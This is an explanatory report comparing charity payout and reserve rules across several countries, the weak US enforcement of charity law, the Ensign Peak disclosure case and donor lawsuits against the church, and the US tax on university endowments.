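To compare these rules, suppose a foundation has investments of 100 million in the local currency. It earns 6 million a year in interest and dividends and spends 3 million on its charitable purposes. It receives no gifts, has set nothing aside for particular projects and has no extra spending from earlier years to count toward this year's minimum. In the United States, it would fall nearly 2 million short of the required payout.

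### Minimums based on assets

Canada's disbursement quota is the amount a charity must spend each year on its own charitable work and on grants. It depends on the average value, over the previous 24 months, of property that the charity does not use for its work or administration. For a charity with more than C$1 million of such property, the rule in the Government of Canada's *Disbursement quota calculation* amounts to:

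quota = C$35,000 + 5% × (average value − C$1 million)

The foundation must therefore spend C$4.985 million, so it is C$1.985 million short. It would have been C$0.5 million short at the flat 3.5 percent rate that applied before 2023. A charity can cover a shortfall with extra spending from the previous five years or the following year, according to the Government of Canada's *Disbursement quota shortfalls and excesses*.

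Charities that run schools or clinics usually meet Canada's spending quota easily, because their own programs count toward it. Under this rule, Harvard would have to spend roughly $3 billion a year. It already spends about twice that, mostly on teaching, research and other work that would count. Much of that money comes from tuition and grants, so the quota would do little to limit the growth of its endowment. *Modernizing Charity Regulation for Greater Efficiency and Better Results* (Phillips, 2025) therefore considers the quota more significant for grantmaking foundations.

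Canada is stricter than the United States in one respect. *The Disbursement Quota*, by the charity lawyers Man and Stadig (2025), explains that administration and management costs do not count toward the quota. It also describes a rule against related charities passing money in circles. A charity that receives a gift from a related charity must spend all of it by the end of the next fiscal year or face a penalty of 110 percent. The charity is exempt from this deadline only if the donor charity does not count the gift toward its own quota.

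Canada has had more trouble punishing charities that spend too little. According to the Government of Canada's 2021 *Backgrounder for Disbursement Quota Consultation*, the tax agency's main tool was revoking a charity's registration. The charity then had a year to transfer all its assets to other charities or pay a 100 percent tax on whatever remained. The agency seldom revoked a registration for a missed quota alone because the punishment seemed disproportionate, but it had no smaller penalty.

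Australia's minimum applies to giving funds (formerly called ancillary funds), which are charitable trusts that invest donations and make grants to charities. A private fund resembles a US private foundation, while a public fund raises money from the wider public. At present, a private fund with A$100 million must distribute A$5 million a year and a public one A$4 million. The example foundation would be short by A$2 million as a private fund or A$1 million as a public one.

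In February 2026 the Australian government announced that the minimum distribution would rise to 6 percent for both kinds of fund. The Australian Taxation Office's *Philanthropy* lists the increase as not yet law. It will apply from the first financial year after the government amends its guidelines for the funds. The Australian Treasury (2026) has promised existing funds two more years to comply. Funds will also be able to spread their distributions over three years, although Philanthropy Australia's *Changes to the minimum distribution for Giving Funds* notes that the details are not yet clear.

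Many funds will not have to change much. The law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2026) cites Treasury data showing that more than two-thirds of public funds and about half of private ones already distributed more than 6 percent. Australian Philanthropic Services opposes the increase because it could erode the funds' capital. The organization also says Treasury's own analysis found that a 5 percent minimum would produce the most giving over the long term.

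That finding depends on how many years count as the long term. If investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation, a fund that pays out 6 percent a year will have given away more in total over the first 38 years than a fund that pays out 5 percent. After that, the 5 percent fund will have given away more. A government that wants to help charities in the next few decades could reasonably choose the higher rate.

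### Limits on keeping income

German charities must use their income by the end of the second year after they receive it, according to the online magazine Tiefgang. Money received in 2026, for example, must be used by the end of 2028. Small organizations are exempt. KPMG's *Kompass Gemeinnützigkeit* (2026) reports that the income limit for this exemption rose from €45,000 to €100,000 a year in 2026.

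The spending deadline does not apply to permitted reserves. VIBSS's *Zeitnahe Mittelverwendung und Ausnahmen*, a guide for sports clubs, explains that an organization may save for a specific purpose if it records what the money is for and when it will use it. A club with a €14,000 timing system that should last seven years, for example, may save €2,000 a year to replace it (VIBSS's *Die Wiederbeschaffungsrücklage*). An organization may also build a free reserve with no stated purpose. Section 62 of the German Fiscal Code limits yearly additions to this reserve to a third of net investment income and a tenth of most other income.

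The foundation could therefore put €2 million a year into a free reserve, which leaves €4 million to spend. It spends only €3 million, so its backlog grows by €1 million a year. But if it counts its spending against its oldest income first, it does not miss a deadline until the end of the ninth year, when its backlog reaches €9 million and the law allows only the €8 million from the latest two years. It could delay this further by saving for a building or another specific project.

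Germany considered abolishing the deadline. Lobbyregister's *Reform des Gemeinnützigkeitsrecht* (2025) records that a large welfare association, the Deutscher Paritätischer Wohlfahrtsverband, opposed this and instead asked for the €100,000 exemption and a longer deadline. Parliament adopted the exemption in December 2025 but did not abolish the deadline.

India uses a tax to discourage nonprofits from saving. According to the Income Tax Department's *Taxable regular income* (2026), a registered nonprofit pays no tax on its regular income if it applies at least 85 percent of it to charitable or religious purposes. A foundation with a regular income of 6 million rupees would have to spend 5.1 million. If it spent only 3 million, it would owe ordinary income tax on the 2.1 million shortfall. It could keep the remaining 0.9 million indefinitely in approved investments.

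The foundation can avoid the tax by telling the authorities what it is saving for. It then has up to five years to use the money, according to the Income Tax Department's *Accumulated income* (2026). If it has not used the 2.1 million rupees by then, it owes 30 percent tax on them, or 630,000 rupees. India also discourages nonprofits from meeting the requirement by passing money to each other. According to Taxsutra's *Application of income*, only 85 percent of a donation to another registered nonprofit counts toward it. If the foundation gave all 3 million rupees to other nonprofits, its shortfall would be 2.55 million.

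Japan limits both the income and the assets of organizations it authorizes as public interest corporations. Before a recent reform, their revenue was not supposed to exceed their expenses. The Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act to Partially Amend the Act on Authorization* says the reform lets them balance the two over several years and treats savings for future public-interest projects as expenses. The reform took effect in 2025 and set the balancing period at five years. The example foundation has a surplus of ¥3 million every year, so it breaks the rule unless it commits the money to future public-interest projects.

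The second Japanese limit applies to property with no specified use, which the law used to call "idle property." A corporation may hold only about as much of this property as it spends on public-interest work in a year. If the foundation's ¥100 million had no specified use, it would exceed the limit by about ¥97 million. But the foundation can usually exempt investments by designating them as a permanent source of income for its work, so the limit mainly restricts money with no recorded purpose.

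Rules that apply only to income let a foundation spend little by holding assets that produce little income, a weakness that led Congress to replace its own rule in 1969. Suppose the foundation moves its money into land and growth stocks that produce only 1 million a year in income, and spends all of that. It would comply in Germany and India, even if its investments gained another 6 million in value. In Canada it would fall about C$4 million short of the required spending. An asset-based rule prevents this, but it may force a foundation to sell investments in a bad year.

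### A duty to explain

Charities in England and Wales have no required payout percentage or fixed deadline for spending income, but trust law requires trustees to spend it within a reasonable time of receiving it. Trustees may keep reserves, and the Charity Commission's *Charity reserves* advises that no single level or range is right for every charity. Trustees must state in their annual report how much they hold in reserve and why, according to IAS Plus' *Charity Commission publishes the results of a review into the disclosure* (2018).

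The foundation breaks no numerical rule here, though its trustees would have to justify keeping half its income each year. A plan to open a hospice in 2030 would probably be reason enough, but a general preference for a larger fund would be much harder to defend as a reasonable delay.

A duty to explain works only if trustees give explanations that outsiders can check, and many do not. In 2018 the Charity Commission reviewed 106 sets of accounts, chosen at random from charities with incomes above £500,000. *Charity reserves policies* reports that fewer than two-thirds gave the required information, and fewer than a quarter stated the correct amount of reserves. Many trustees seemed to think that all unrestricted funds were reserves, even when much of the money was tied up in buildings. That mistake makes a charity look richer than it is, which could lead trustees to save too little and critics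 to accuse them of saving too much.

The research consultancy nfpSynergy argues that a new emphasis on avoiding sudden closures has displaced the principle that charities should spend income within a reasonable time, though the principle is still in the regulator's guidance. The Commission accepts that its influence is limited, because trustees decide on reserves (Charity Commission's *Trustees must engage with finance guidance, says charity regulator*).

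### What happened when Canada changed its quota

Among these six places, researchers appear to have measured giving before and after a rule change only in Canada. Australia's increase has not taken effect, and the latest Japanese and German changes are too recent to study this way. There seems to be no comparable study of the older rules in Germany, India or Japan, and the English review covered disclosure, not how much charities saved.

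Canada introduced its quota in 1976. It originally required foundations to spend 90 percent of the previous year's tax-receipted donations, and private foundations also had to spend 5 percent of their investments. The government later lowered the investment part to 4.5 percent and then, in 2004, to 3.5 percent, which it considered closer to long-term real returns. It dropped the donation part in 2010.

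The 2004 cut helps show whether foundations would give less if the law let them, which the American evidence leaves open. Future of Good's *How foundations responded to the 2004-2005 disbursement quota reduction* describes a study by Nathan Grasse and others at Carleton University. The study used tax returns from 2000 to 2017 for foundations with more than C$500,000. After the cut, foundations that had given close to the minimum reduced their payouts as a share of assets. So did foundations that had given more than the minimum, although the old rule had already allowed them to give less. The researchers compare this to a lower speed limit that makes every driver slow down, not just the fastest.

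The study suggests that foundations also treat a legal minimum as a guide to what is normal. But the cut applied to all foundations at once, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Foundations had lobbied for the lower rate while markets were fluctuating, and the worries behind that lobbying could have made them more cautious even without the cut. If their investments later rose faster than their grants, payouts would also have fallen as a share of assets.

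The 2023 increase came after campaigners argued that foundations had grown rich while charities struggled through the pandemic. In *A Rising Tide?*, Lasby (2026) identified about 1,190 foundations that had been spending less than the new quota would require. In their first year under the new rule, they spent C$711 million more than the year before, and Lasby attributes 97 percent of the extra spending to higher payout rates. Payout rates had clustered around 3.5 percent and now clustered more loosely around 5 percent, though some foundations remained at the old rate.

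The increase is large enough that the new quota probably caused much of it, but C$711 million may overstate the effect. Lasby selected these foundations because they had been giving less than the new minimum. Grants vary from year to year, so some of these foundations would probably have given more the next year anyway. Lasby reduced this problem by allowing for extra spending in the previous five years. But the study does not compare the change in their giving with that of foundations that already met the new quota.

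Operating charities also received less than supporters had hoped. In 2022 Kate Bahen of the research organization Charity Intelligence Canada predicted that the higher rate would send operating charities another C$954 million a year (The Logic's *Liberals plan to order increase in charity foundations spending*). Only 36 percent of the C$711 million, or about C$256 million, went to registered charities and other qualified recipients. Another 31 percent went to groups that were not qualified recipients, which charities had only recently gained permission to fund. Foundations spent the rest on their own charitable activities.

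Of the affected foundations, 54 percent spent less than the new quota in the first year. Their combined shortfall was C$133 million, fairly small beside the overall increase. Krynitzki (2026), in *Early Insights on Disbursement Quota Data*, an article for the foundations' association, replies that no one can tell from one year's data who broke the rule, because foundations can count extra spending from other years toward the quota. Some of the foundations may also have stopped operating. Weak investment returns just before the change made it harder to comply, but Lasby found that about half of the foundations that fell short had enough net revenue to cover the gap.

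### Objections to quotas

Canada kept the 3.5 percent rate on the first C$1 million because small charities may earn lower returns. The concession is worth at most C$15,000 a year. A foundation with C$1.5 million must spend C$60,000 instead of the C$75,000 that a flat 5 percent rate would require, a reduction of 20 percent. For a foundation with C$10 million, the reduction is 3 percent. Among the affected foundations, about 40 percent of the smallest fifth met their new quota, compared with just over half of the largest fifth. The smallest were also more likely to have spent less than 3.5 percent before the change, so the higher rate cannot be their only difficulty. Community Foundations of Canada's *Navigating change* recommends that the government consider whether smaller foundations can last under the present rates.

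Because administration does not count toward the quota, the rule can also encourage foundations to relabel more of their staff's existing work as charitable. Man and Stadig note that the tax agency has given no guidance on how to treat an employee who spends 90 percent of their time on charitable work and 10 percent on administration. Private foundations reported 38 percent of their extra spending in 2023 as their own charitable activities. Some of that may be relabelling, but the tax returns do not show how much. The returns are also full of mistakes, and Phillips reports that 80 percent of charities still send them by mail or fax.

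Some foundations want impact investments, which aim to earn a return while doing some good, to count toward the quota. Jaques and Elsharkawy (2026), in *The Disbursement Quota Matters to Everyone*, argue that these should not replace grants. If the example foundation could count a C$2 million loan to a housing developer, it would meet its quota without giving away any more money, and it would expect the loan to be repaid. The US rule addresses this by adding loan repayments to the amount a foundation must later pay out. In December 2025, Australia's tax office published a draft ruling on the similar question of which benefits count toward a fund's minimum.

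The objection about risk is plausible but untested. Man and Stadig argue that a foundation struggling to meet its quota may choose riskier investments, possibly in breach of its legal duties. The pressure to do so is greatest when the donor has allowed the foundation to spend only income. If such an endowment earns 4 percent in interest, the foundation cannot pay out 5 percent from it unless a court allows it to spend the principal, so it must otherwise find the difference elsewhere. Canadian tax returns do not show how foundations invest, so nobody can yet tell whether portfolios became riskier after 2023. Lasby found little sign that more foundations were selling assets to meet the quota. US universities, which face no quota, also keep most of their endowments in risky assets.

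The foundations' association planned to survey foundations' investments in fall 2026, which may provide better evidence. Mangin (2026), in *Preparing for the Federal Review of Charity Tax Rules*, expects the government to review the quota in 2027.

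## Charity regulators and the Ensign Peak case

US universities, hospitals and churches face no spending minimum, so anyone who thinks one of them is saving too much must rely on general charity law, and must first find someone with the right to sue.

### Who can sue a charity

The right to bring a case is called standing, and it usually requires a personal stake in the dispute. A shareholder has a stake in how a company uses its money. A student who thinks a rich university should cut tuition generally does not have one, and neither does a hungry person who thinks a food bank should spend its reserves. Courts regard a charity as serving the public as a whole. They also worry that charities would spend their money on lawyers if any member of the public could sue.

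Donors also have little power to enforce the terms of a gift, because a completed gift belongs to the charity. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation that had given money for scholarships in medical fields complained that the university had closed its nursing school and moved the money into its general funds. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue, because it had not reserved the right to sue when it made the gift.

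Some donors, however, write a right to sue into the gift agreement, many states let the person who created a charitable trust enforce its terms, and a trustee can sue fellow trustees. But a donor's rights usually cover only that donor's gift, so a donor who wins may force a university to spend a scholarship fund on scholarships but cannot make it spend its quasi-endowment.

Oversight of charities therefore falls mainly to the state attorney general and the IRS. An attorney general can ask a court to remove trustees, recover misused money or enforce the terms of a gift. In many states, the attorney general also reviews a nonprofit's conversion into a business. The IRS can tax insiders who take too much from a charity, and it can revoke the charity's tax exemption.

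### How many people are watching

In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, Lott and colleagues (2016) found that state offices nationwide had about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time employee for this work. The IRS recognized about 1.6 million charities in fiscal 2025, so if state staffing has not changed much, there are roughly 4,500 charities per employee.

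The IRS examines very few charities' returns. In fiscal 2025 it examined 889 of the annual returns that most charities and other exempt organizations file (Forms 990, 990-EZ and 990-N), according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Exempt organizations filed about 1.8 million returns that year, or roughly 2,000 for each of those examinations. That total includes other forms, so the true examination rate is somewhat higher. The IRS examined at most 77 private foundation returns, so a foundation that misstates its payout has little reason to expect an examination.

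The 889 examinations were 33 percent more than the year before, but the number had fallen 35 percent in fiscal 2024. Fox Rothschild (2026), a law firm, calls the increase "extraordinary", although its yearly percentages imply about 2,700 examinations in fiscal 2016, three times as many as in 2025.

The IRS also has far fewer people now. CPA Practice Advisor (2025) reported that the division overseeing exempt organizations, pension plans and government entities had lost 569 employees, a quarter of its staff. Many of them stayed on the payroll until the end of September 2025, so the figures for that fiscal year do not show the full effect. The *Snapshot Report* from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that 31,273 employees across the IRS had left or agreed to leave between January 2025 and January 2026, including about a third of the revenue agents, who carry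 out many of its examinations. After some new hiring, the agency was 28 percent smaller.

TIGTA (2026) reported that the IRS completed 15 percent fewer examinations of exempt organizations in fiscal 2025 than in 2021. It also completed fewer compliance checks, a lighter form of review, and revoked fewer exemptions for rule violations. TIGTA expects staff departures to affect the future work of the division that oversees these organizations.

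More examinations would not necessarily mean more attention to savings. Fox Rothschild says the Trump administration's public statements suggest that its focus has moved from educational institutions to left-leaning groups. The administration has also threatened to revoke the tax exemptions of organizations whose missions it opposes, including universities. In September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would give organizations a right to appeal a revocation, but its prospects in the House were doubtful, according to The NonProfit Times' *U.S. Senate Passes Bill With NPO Protection Provisions*. A regulator with wide discretion to decide which charities hold too much money could use that discretion against political opponents.

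### What regulators can challenge

Even a well-staffed regulator could do little about a charity that merely saves.

| What the charity does | Can a regulator challenge it? |
|---|---|
| Sells land to a trustee for less than it is worth | Yes, as self-dealing |
| Tells donors that their gifts will buy meals, then spends them on something else | Yes, as fraud |
| Spends a scholarship gift on a stadium | Yes, as a breach of the gift's terms |
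| Puts its whole fund into one risky company | Often, as imprudent investment |
| Adds a surplus to its investments every year for decades | Rarely |

In the land sale, a court can compare the price with an appraisal. To rule against a charity for saving too much, a court would have to decide how much the charity needs, and the research on excess endowments shows how hard that is. Courts generally accept a board's decision if the board acted honestly and with reasonable care. UPMIFA sets no minimum level of spending that a court could apply.

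The IRS has one rule that might apply, a 1964 ruling that a charity's program should be "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources. A charity with $1 billion that spent $10,000 a year on its mission would presumably fail this test. But the IRS has never said what percentage of its resources a charity must spend, and it has rarely used the test against a charity just for saving money.

### Whether state rules change what nonprofits do

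*Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2005) tested whether state oversight affects nonprofits. It scored each state's laws on nonprofit governance and compared the scores with local nonprofits' finances. In states whose laws did more to detect misconduct, for example by requiring regular reports, nonprofits spent more on charity and paid insiders less. Nonprofits under stronger rules also spread their resources more evenly over time and did more when the local economy was weak.

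These results fit those of Fisman and Hubbard, who found that nonprofits in states with strong oversight saved a larger share of their donations. Strong oversight may therefore lead nonprofits both to save more and to use their reserves better. But the evidence comes from comparing states, and those with strict reporting laws may differ in other ways, such as having larger cities or more active donors. The scores also measure the laws as written, which may have little to do with how often anyone enforces them. If the results are right, reporting helps even when regulators have few staff, perhaps because journalists and donors read the reports too.

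### The Bishop Estate

An attorney general can still act forcefully, as Hawaii's did against the trustees of the Bishop Estate. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left her land in trust to support the schools for Hawaiian children now called the Kamehameha Schools. By the 1990s the trust was one of the richest charities in the country. The justices of the state supreme court chose its five trustees, who were each paying themselves roughly $800,000 to $900,000 a year.

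In August 1997 five prominent residents of Hawaii accused the trustees of mismanagement in a newspaper essay called "Broken Trust". Two of them, Samuel King and Randall Roth, told the story in a 2006 book of the same name. The governor asked the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate, and she went to court to remove the trustees. The IRS, which had been auditing the estate, threatened to revoke its tax exemption unless the trustees left. All five trustees had left by the end of 1999.

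One complaint was that the trustees had accumulated income. A court-appointed reviewer found that they had added about $350 million of income to the principal instead of spending it on the schools. The princess's will told the trustees to spend the income on the schools, so the court could judge them by her instructions without deciding how large an endowment the schools needed. The case also involved high pay and personal dealings, which regulators can challenge at any charity.

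Bronster lost her job over the investigation. In April 1999, shortly before the courts began to remove the trustees, the state senate refused to confirm her for another term. An attorney general who takes on a powerful charity may therefore need courage as well as money and staff.

### Why churches report less

Most sizable US charities must file a public tax return each year that shows their assets, spending and executives' pay. Churches and their "integrated auxiliaries", such as a church's own investment arm, do not have to file one. They also do not have to apply for tax-exempt status, according to the IRS's data book. Many states exempt religious organizations from registering with the attorney general.

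Congress kept the exemption for churches when it extended the filing requirement to most other charities in 1969. The usual justification is the First Amendment, which limits government involvement in religion. An official who reviewed a church's accounts might have to decide whether a missionary's trip or a new temple was a proper religious expense. Since 1984, a senior official has also had to put the grounds for suspicion in writing before the IRS can open a tax inquiry into a church.

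These are stronger reasons for officials not to judge a church's spending than for its members not to see the totals. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, like other churches, files public accounts in Britain and Canada. In the United States, most of what the public knows about its investments came from a leak and from disclosures required by a stock market rule.

### Surplus tithing from 1997

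The church, based in Salt Lake City, asks its members to give a tenth of their income, known as tithing. When it collects more than it spends, it invests some of the surplus. In 1997 it created a nonprofit called Ensign Peak Advisors to manage these investments, then worth about $7 billion. Ensign Peak had no shareholders or members, according to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. Its board consisted of its managing director, who reported to the church's leaders, and the church's three senior financial officers, called the Presiding Bishopric.

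A former employee said the fund held about $100 billion by 2019. The *Washington Post* reported his estimate that the church collected about $7 billion a year, spent $6 billion and saved the rest. These figures are roughly consistent, since a fund that started with $7 billion, added $1 billion a year and earned 8 percent would hold about $94 billion after 22 years. The church would have contributed only $29 billion of that, and the other $65 billion would be investment returns that nobody had decided to spend.

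### Thirteen companies

An investment manager that controls at least $100 million in US-listed stocks must publicly disclose them every quarter on Form 13F. Ensign Peak's senior managers knew about this rule by 1998 and told the church's leaders. The SEC found that the church approved a plan to file the forms under other names because it feared "negative consequences" if people learned how large its portfolio was.

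The first company used for this purpose had an address in Glendale, California, where it did no business. In 2005 the church realized that somebody might trace the company back to it, because the person who signed the company's forms was listed in a public directory as a church employee. Ensign Peak then set up a second company in Delaware. As the portfolio grew, Ensign Peak worried that one company holding so much stock would attract attention, so from 2011 it created more companies like it and divided the stock among them. There were eventually thirteen companies.

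Ensign Peak chose people with common names and little presence on social media to sign the forms, and gave them only the signature pages. Each company had a local phone number that went straight to voicemail. A senior manager told one signatory to pass on messages from regulators and delete the rest. The forms stated that each company made its own investment decisions, but Ensign Peak made all of them. The church's internal auditors reviewed the arrangement in 2014 and 2017 and warned that the SEC might object.

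In May 2018 a website linked the companies to the church and reported that their holdings totaled about $32 billion. Two of the signatories resigned over what they had been asked to do. Ensign Peak replaced them and kept filing the same way until February 2020, when it reported $37.8 billion in stocks under its own name.

### The whistleblower and the church's reply

The whistleblower was David Nielsen, whom The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) describes as a former senior portfolio manager at Ensign Peak. His complaint, *Letter to an IRS Director*, became public in December 2019. According to the appeals court's opinion in a later lawsuit, *In re The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints Tithing Litigation* (Hartz, 2026), the complaint's two main claims were that the church had understated its wealth and that it had improperly put tithing into commercial ventures.

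The IRS has not announced any action against the church. This is only weak evidence that it took none, because the law forbids it to discuss a taxpayer's affairs, but even the donors who later sued the church told the court that the IRS had "evidently found nothing of interest". The commensurate test may not have helped Nielsen much. Ensign Peak would look idle if the IRS compared the fund's own charitable spending with its assets, but if the IRS treated the fund as part of the church, it would have to count the billions of dollars a year that the church spends on religious and charitable work.

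The church said it followed the law and was building a "prudent reserve for the future". Its leaders have compared this to the biblical parable of the talents, in which a master praises the servants who put his money to work. The church is also growing. *A record half-million converts this year* (Noyce, 2026) reports 385,490 converts in 2025 and a further 20 percent rise in 2026. New congregations need buildings that their members may not be able to afford. The presiding bishop, Christopher Waddell, said in October 2026 that leaders rely on professionals and "inspiration from the Lord" to decide how to use the money.

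The fund was too large to be only a reserve against bad years. If Nielsen's numbers were right, $100 billion would have covered almost 17 years of the church's spending with no other income. At a 5 percent payout rate, a fund worth 20 annual budgets could cover all of the church's spending indefinitely, so by 2019 the church was most of the way to not needing tithing. Leaders who expect their church to last until the end of the world might reasonably want that, but members who give a tenth of their income might have wanted to know about it.

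Another reported reason for secrecy was the church's fear that tithing would fall if members knew about the fund. Ensign Peak's head told the *Wall Street Journal* this, according to a February 2020 Salt Lake Tribune headline quoted in Hartz's opinion. Donors have little reason to withhold their next gift if they do not know how much the organization already has.

### What the SEC punished

In February 2023 the SEC found that Ensign Peak had broken the law by failing to file the forms in its own name and by filing misleading ones. It also found that the church had caused these violations. Ensign Peak paid $4 million and the church $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. In a statement quoted by The Wealth Advisor, the church said it regretted "mistakes made" and considered the matter closed.

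The SEC did not object to the accumulation, and Ensign Peak could have built the same portfolio if it had filed accurate forms from the beginning. Charity law did not require the church to tell its donors about the fund, and the rule Ensign Peak broke exists to inform investors about who owns large amounts of stock. At a return of 5 percent a year, the $37.8 billion of stocks would earn the $5 million penalty in about a day.

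The forms now give the public a partial view of Ensign Peak's investments, since they leave out bonds, cash, private companies and land. Semerad (2026), in *LDS Church has billions of reasons to root for Jensen Huang's Nvidia*, reports that Ensign Peak disclosed $60.6 billion of stocks for the third quarter of 2026, about twice as much as in early 2020. The Widow's Mite Report, a website run by anonymous current and former church members, estimates that the church's investments were worth about $231 billion at the end of 2025. If that is right, the forms cover about a quarter of them. The church does not publish what it spends from the fund, so outsiders cannot calculate a payout rate as they can for Harvard or the Ford Foundation.

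### The donors' lawsuits

Members who objected to the accumulation could not simply ask a court to make the church spend more, because they would have had trouble establishing standing. Several instead sued for their own money back, claiming the church had deceived them. A fraud claim avoids the standing problem because a person who was tricked into giving has suffered a personal loss. But a donor who wins gets a refund, and the charity does not have to spend the rest of its money any faster.

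James Huntsman, who had given the church millions of dollars, sued it in 2021 over City Creek Center, a shopping mall in Salt Lake City. The church had said it would not use tithing to build the mall, then put $1.4 billion from Ensign Peak into it. In January 2025, all eleven judges on a federal appeals court panel ruled for the church. They found that "no reasonable juror" could conclude that it had misrepresented the source of the money (The Salt Lake Tribune, *LDS Church prevails*, 2025). The church had said it would use earnings on its reserves, and it did so. The ruling depends on a distinction that many donors may never have considered, between tithing and the returns on invested tithing.

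Laura Gaddy and two other former members sued the church in 2019, mainly over its account of its own history, and later added claims about tithing. An appeals court rejected their case in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2026, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Supreme Court’s rejection of a major case shuts the door* (2026).

The third case challenged the accumulation most directly. Starting in October 2023, nine donors filed lawsuits, which the courts combined. They sought to represent everyone in the United States who had given to the church since 1997. A district judge dismissed the case in April 2025 because Utah allows only three years to sue for fraud, counted from when a reasonably careful person would have discovered it. News organizations across the country had covered Nielsen's report between December 2019 and February 2020. The donors replied that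 they had not understood what was happening until a television program in May 2023. On August 31, 2026, the appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal.

The time limit was hard on donors who wanted proof before they sued. The three years, counted from the first news reports, ran out between December 2022 and February 2023, and the SEC published its findings on February 21, 2023. A donor who waited for an official account of the thirteen companies would probably have been too late. The appeals court answered that donors who doubted whether Nielsen was right should have investigated. Others sued in time, including three members who had no lawyer.

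The district judge had given other reasons for dismissing the case, which the appeals court did not need to consider. One was that the church owed its donors no fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to manage the money in their interests. If other courts agree, donors would have little basis for suing a church unless they could prove that it lied to them.

No federal tithing case against the church remains, according to Deseret News (2026), which the church owns. *Court dismisses another LDS tithing case* (Semerad, 2026) concludes that the August decision rules out future lawsuits based on Nielsen's allegations. None of the three decisions settled whether the First Amendment prevents courts from hearing donors' complaints about how a church uses their money. A lawsuit by a donor, David O'Connell, against the US Conference of Catholic Bishops may decide that question. The Supreme Court refused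 the bishops' request to let them end the case early, and the case is continuing in a lower court.

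## Congress and university endowments, 2008 to 2026

Courts and regulators can rarely stop a university from saving, but Congress can change the law. Since 2008 it has questioned the richest universities about their endowments, taxed their investment income and then raised the tax on the very richest, but it has never required them to spend more.

### Questions in 2008 and 2016

In January 2008 Senators Max Baucus and Charles Grassley, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to the 136 US colleges with endowments of at least $500 million. Their letter, reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley* (2008), asked for ten years of figures on tuition, student aid, gifts and payouts. Any college that paid out less than 5 percent of its endowment had to explain how this met the needs of its current students. The senators also asked how much of the endowment donors had restricted,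 how much the board had restricted, and whether the president's pay depended on the fund's growth.

Grassley said the answers would help Congress decide on "a potential pay-out requirement". Harvard, Yale and Dartmouth had already announced more student aid since a committee hearing the previous September, and Stanford followed in February. The threat of a payout rule may have encouraged them, but hundreds of colleges had just reported double-digit endowment growth, so the richest could easily afford more aid anyway. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that the committee had not formally considered a 5 percent rule while it reviewed the replies. Congress never passed one, and the crash that autumn made it harder to argue that universities had money to spare.

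Congressional committees sent wealthy universities more questions in 2016. Princeton University (2016) replied that its own funds supplied more than 93 percent of its $138.2 million undergraduate scholarship budget, and that 80 percent of those funds came from the endowment. By those figures, the endowment supplied about $103 million a year. At a House hearing in September, the subcommittee's chairman, Peter Roskam, suggested using the tax code to encourage donors to give to scholarships. In December 2017, Congress instead imposed a tax on wealthy universities.

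### The 1.4 percent tax of 2017

The 2017 tax took 1.4 percent of the net investment income of private universities with at least 500 students and $500,000 in endowment per student. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report No. 1529* (2026) traces the reasoning to an argument in a Senate explanation of the bill that some endowments had grown out of proportion to what their universities did for students, many of whom received no scholarships. Congress modeled the tax on the one that private foundations pay, but left out the payout requirement that foundations also face.

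In 2018 Congress changed the enrollment test to count only tuition-paying students. The Bar Association understands that Congress meant to spare Berea College in Kentucky, which has a large endowment and charges no tuition. The change later gave Princeton a way to avoid the tax.

### Three rates from 2025

In 2025 the House passed a bill with a top rate of 21 percent and an exemption for religious universities. The Senate reduced the top rate to 8 percent, and its parliamentarian ruled that the religious exemption broke the rules for budget bills. *Will Princeton Avoid Endowment Tax by Increasing Financial Aid?* (Connell, 2025) reports that Notre Dame therefore faces an estimated tax of $54 million a year. The law also raised the enrollment threshold to 3,000 tuition-paying students, which released dozens of liberal arts colleges from the tax. Colleges below the threshold are exempt however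 large their endowments per student.

The rate depends on what the law calls the "student adjusted endowment". To calculate it, a university takes the value of its assets at the end of the previous tax year, excluding those it uses directly for its mission, such as classrooms, and divides by its number of full-time students, counting part-time students as fractions. The rates below come from the statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Excise Tax Based on Investment Income of Private Colleges and Universities*. The three universities are hypothetical, and each has 10,000 students and taxable investment income equal to 6 percent of its endowment.

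| Endowment per student | Rate | Example endowment | Taxable income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% | $6 billion | $360 million | $5 million |
| Above $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% | $12 billion | $720 million | $28.8 million |
| Above $2 million | 8% | $25 billion | $1.5 billion | $120 million |

The rate applies to all of a university's investment income, not just the part above a threshold. A university with 10,000 students and an endowment of exactly $20 billion would owe $48 million, and one more dollar would double its bill. The thresholds do not rise with inflation. A university with $1.5 million per student will pass the $2 million threshold in about ten years if its endowment grows by 3 percent a year and its enrollment stays the same.

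Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the changes to raise only $761 million over ten years. That figure looks low, because the economist Phillip Levine estimated that Princeton's tax bill alone would rise by $184 million a year. Part of the gap comes from small colleges that no longer pay the tax, and the committee may have expected some universities to avoid it.

### Whether a university can lower its tax

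Spending more does little to reduce a university's tax, because the tax applies to investment income whether or not the university spends it. As the Tax Policy Center's *The Endowment Tax Serves No Clear Purpose* points out, a university can deduct the cost of managing its endowment but not the cost of teaching or financial aid. If two universities each earn $1.5 billion in investment income and pay the 8 percent rate, both owe $120 million, even if one spends all its income on scholarships and the other reinvests it.

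A smaller fund does earn less in later years. If the university in the top band spends an extra $100 million, its taxable income falls by about $6 million a year and its tax by $480,000. But if it raises the money by selling shares it bought for $40 million, it owes $4.8 million in tax on the gain, equal to ten years of those savings.

Spending lowers a university's tax much more when its endowment per student is just above a threshold. Suppose a university has a $21 billion endowment and 10,000 students, or $2.1 million per student. If it spends $1 billion of that on laboratories, which do not count toward the endowment, it drops to the 4 percent rate and roughly halves its tax.

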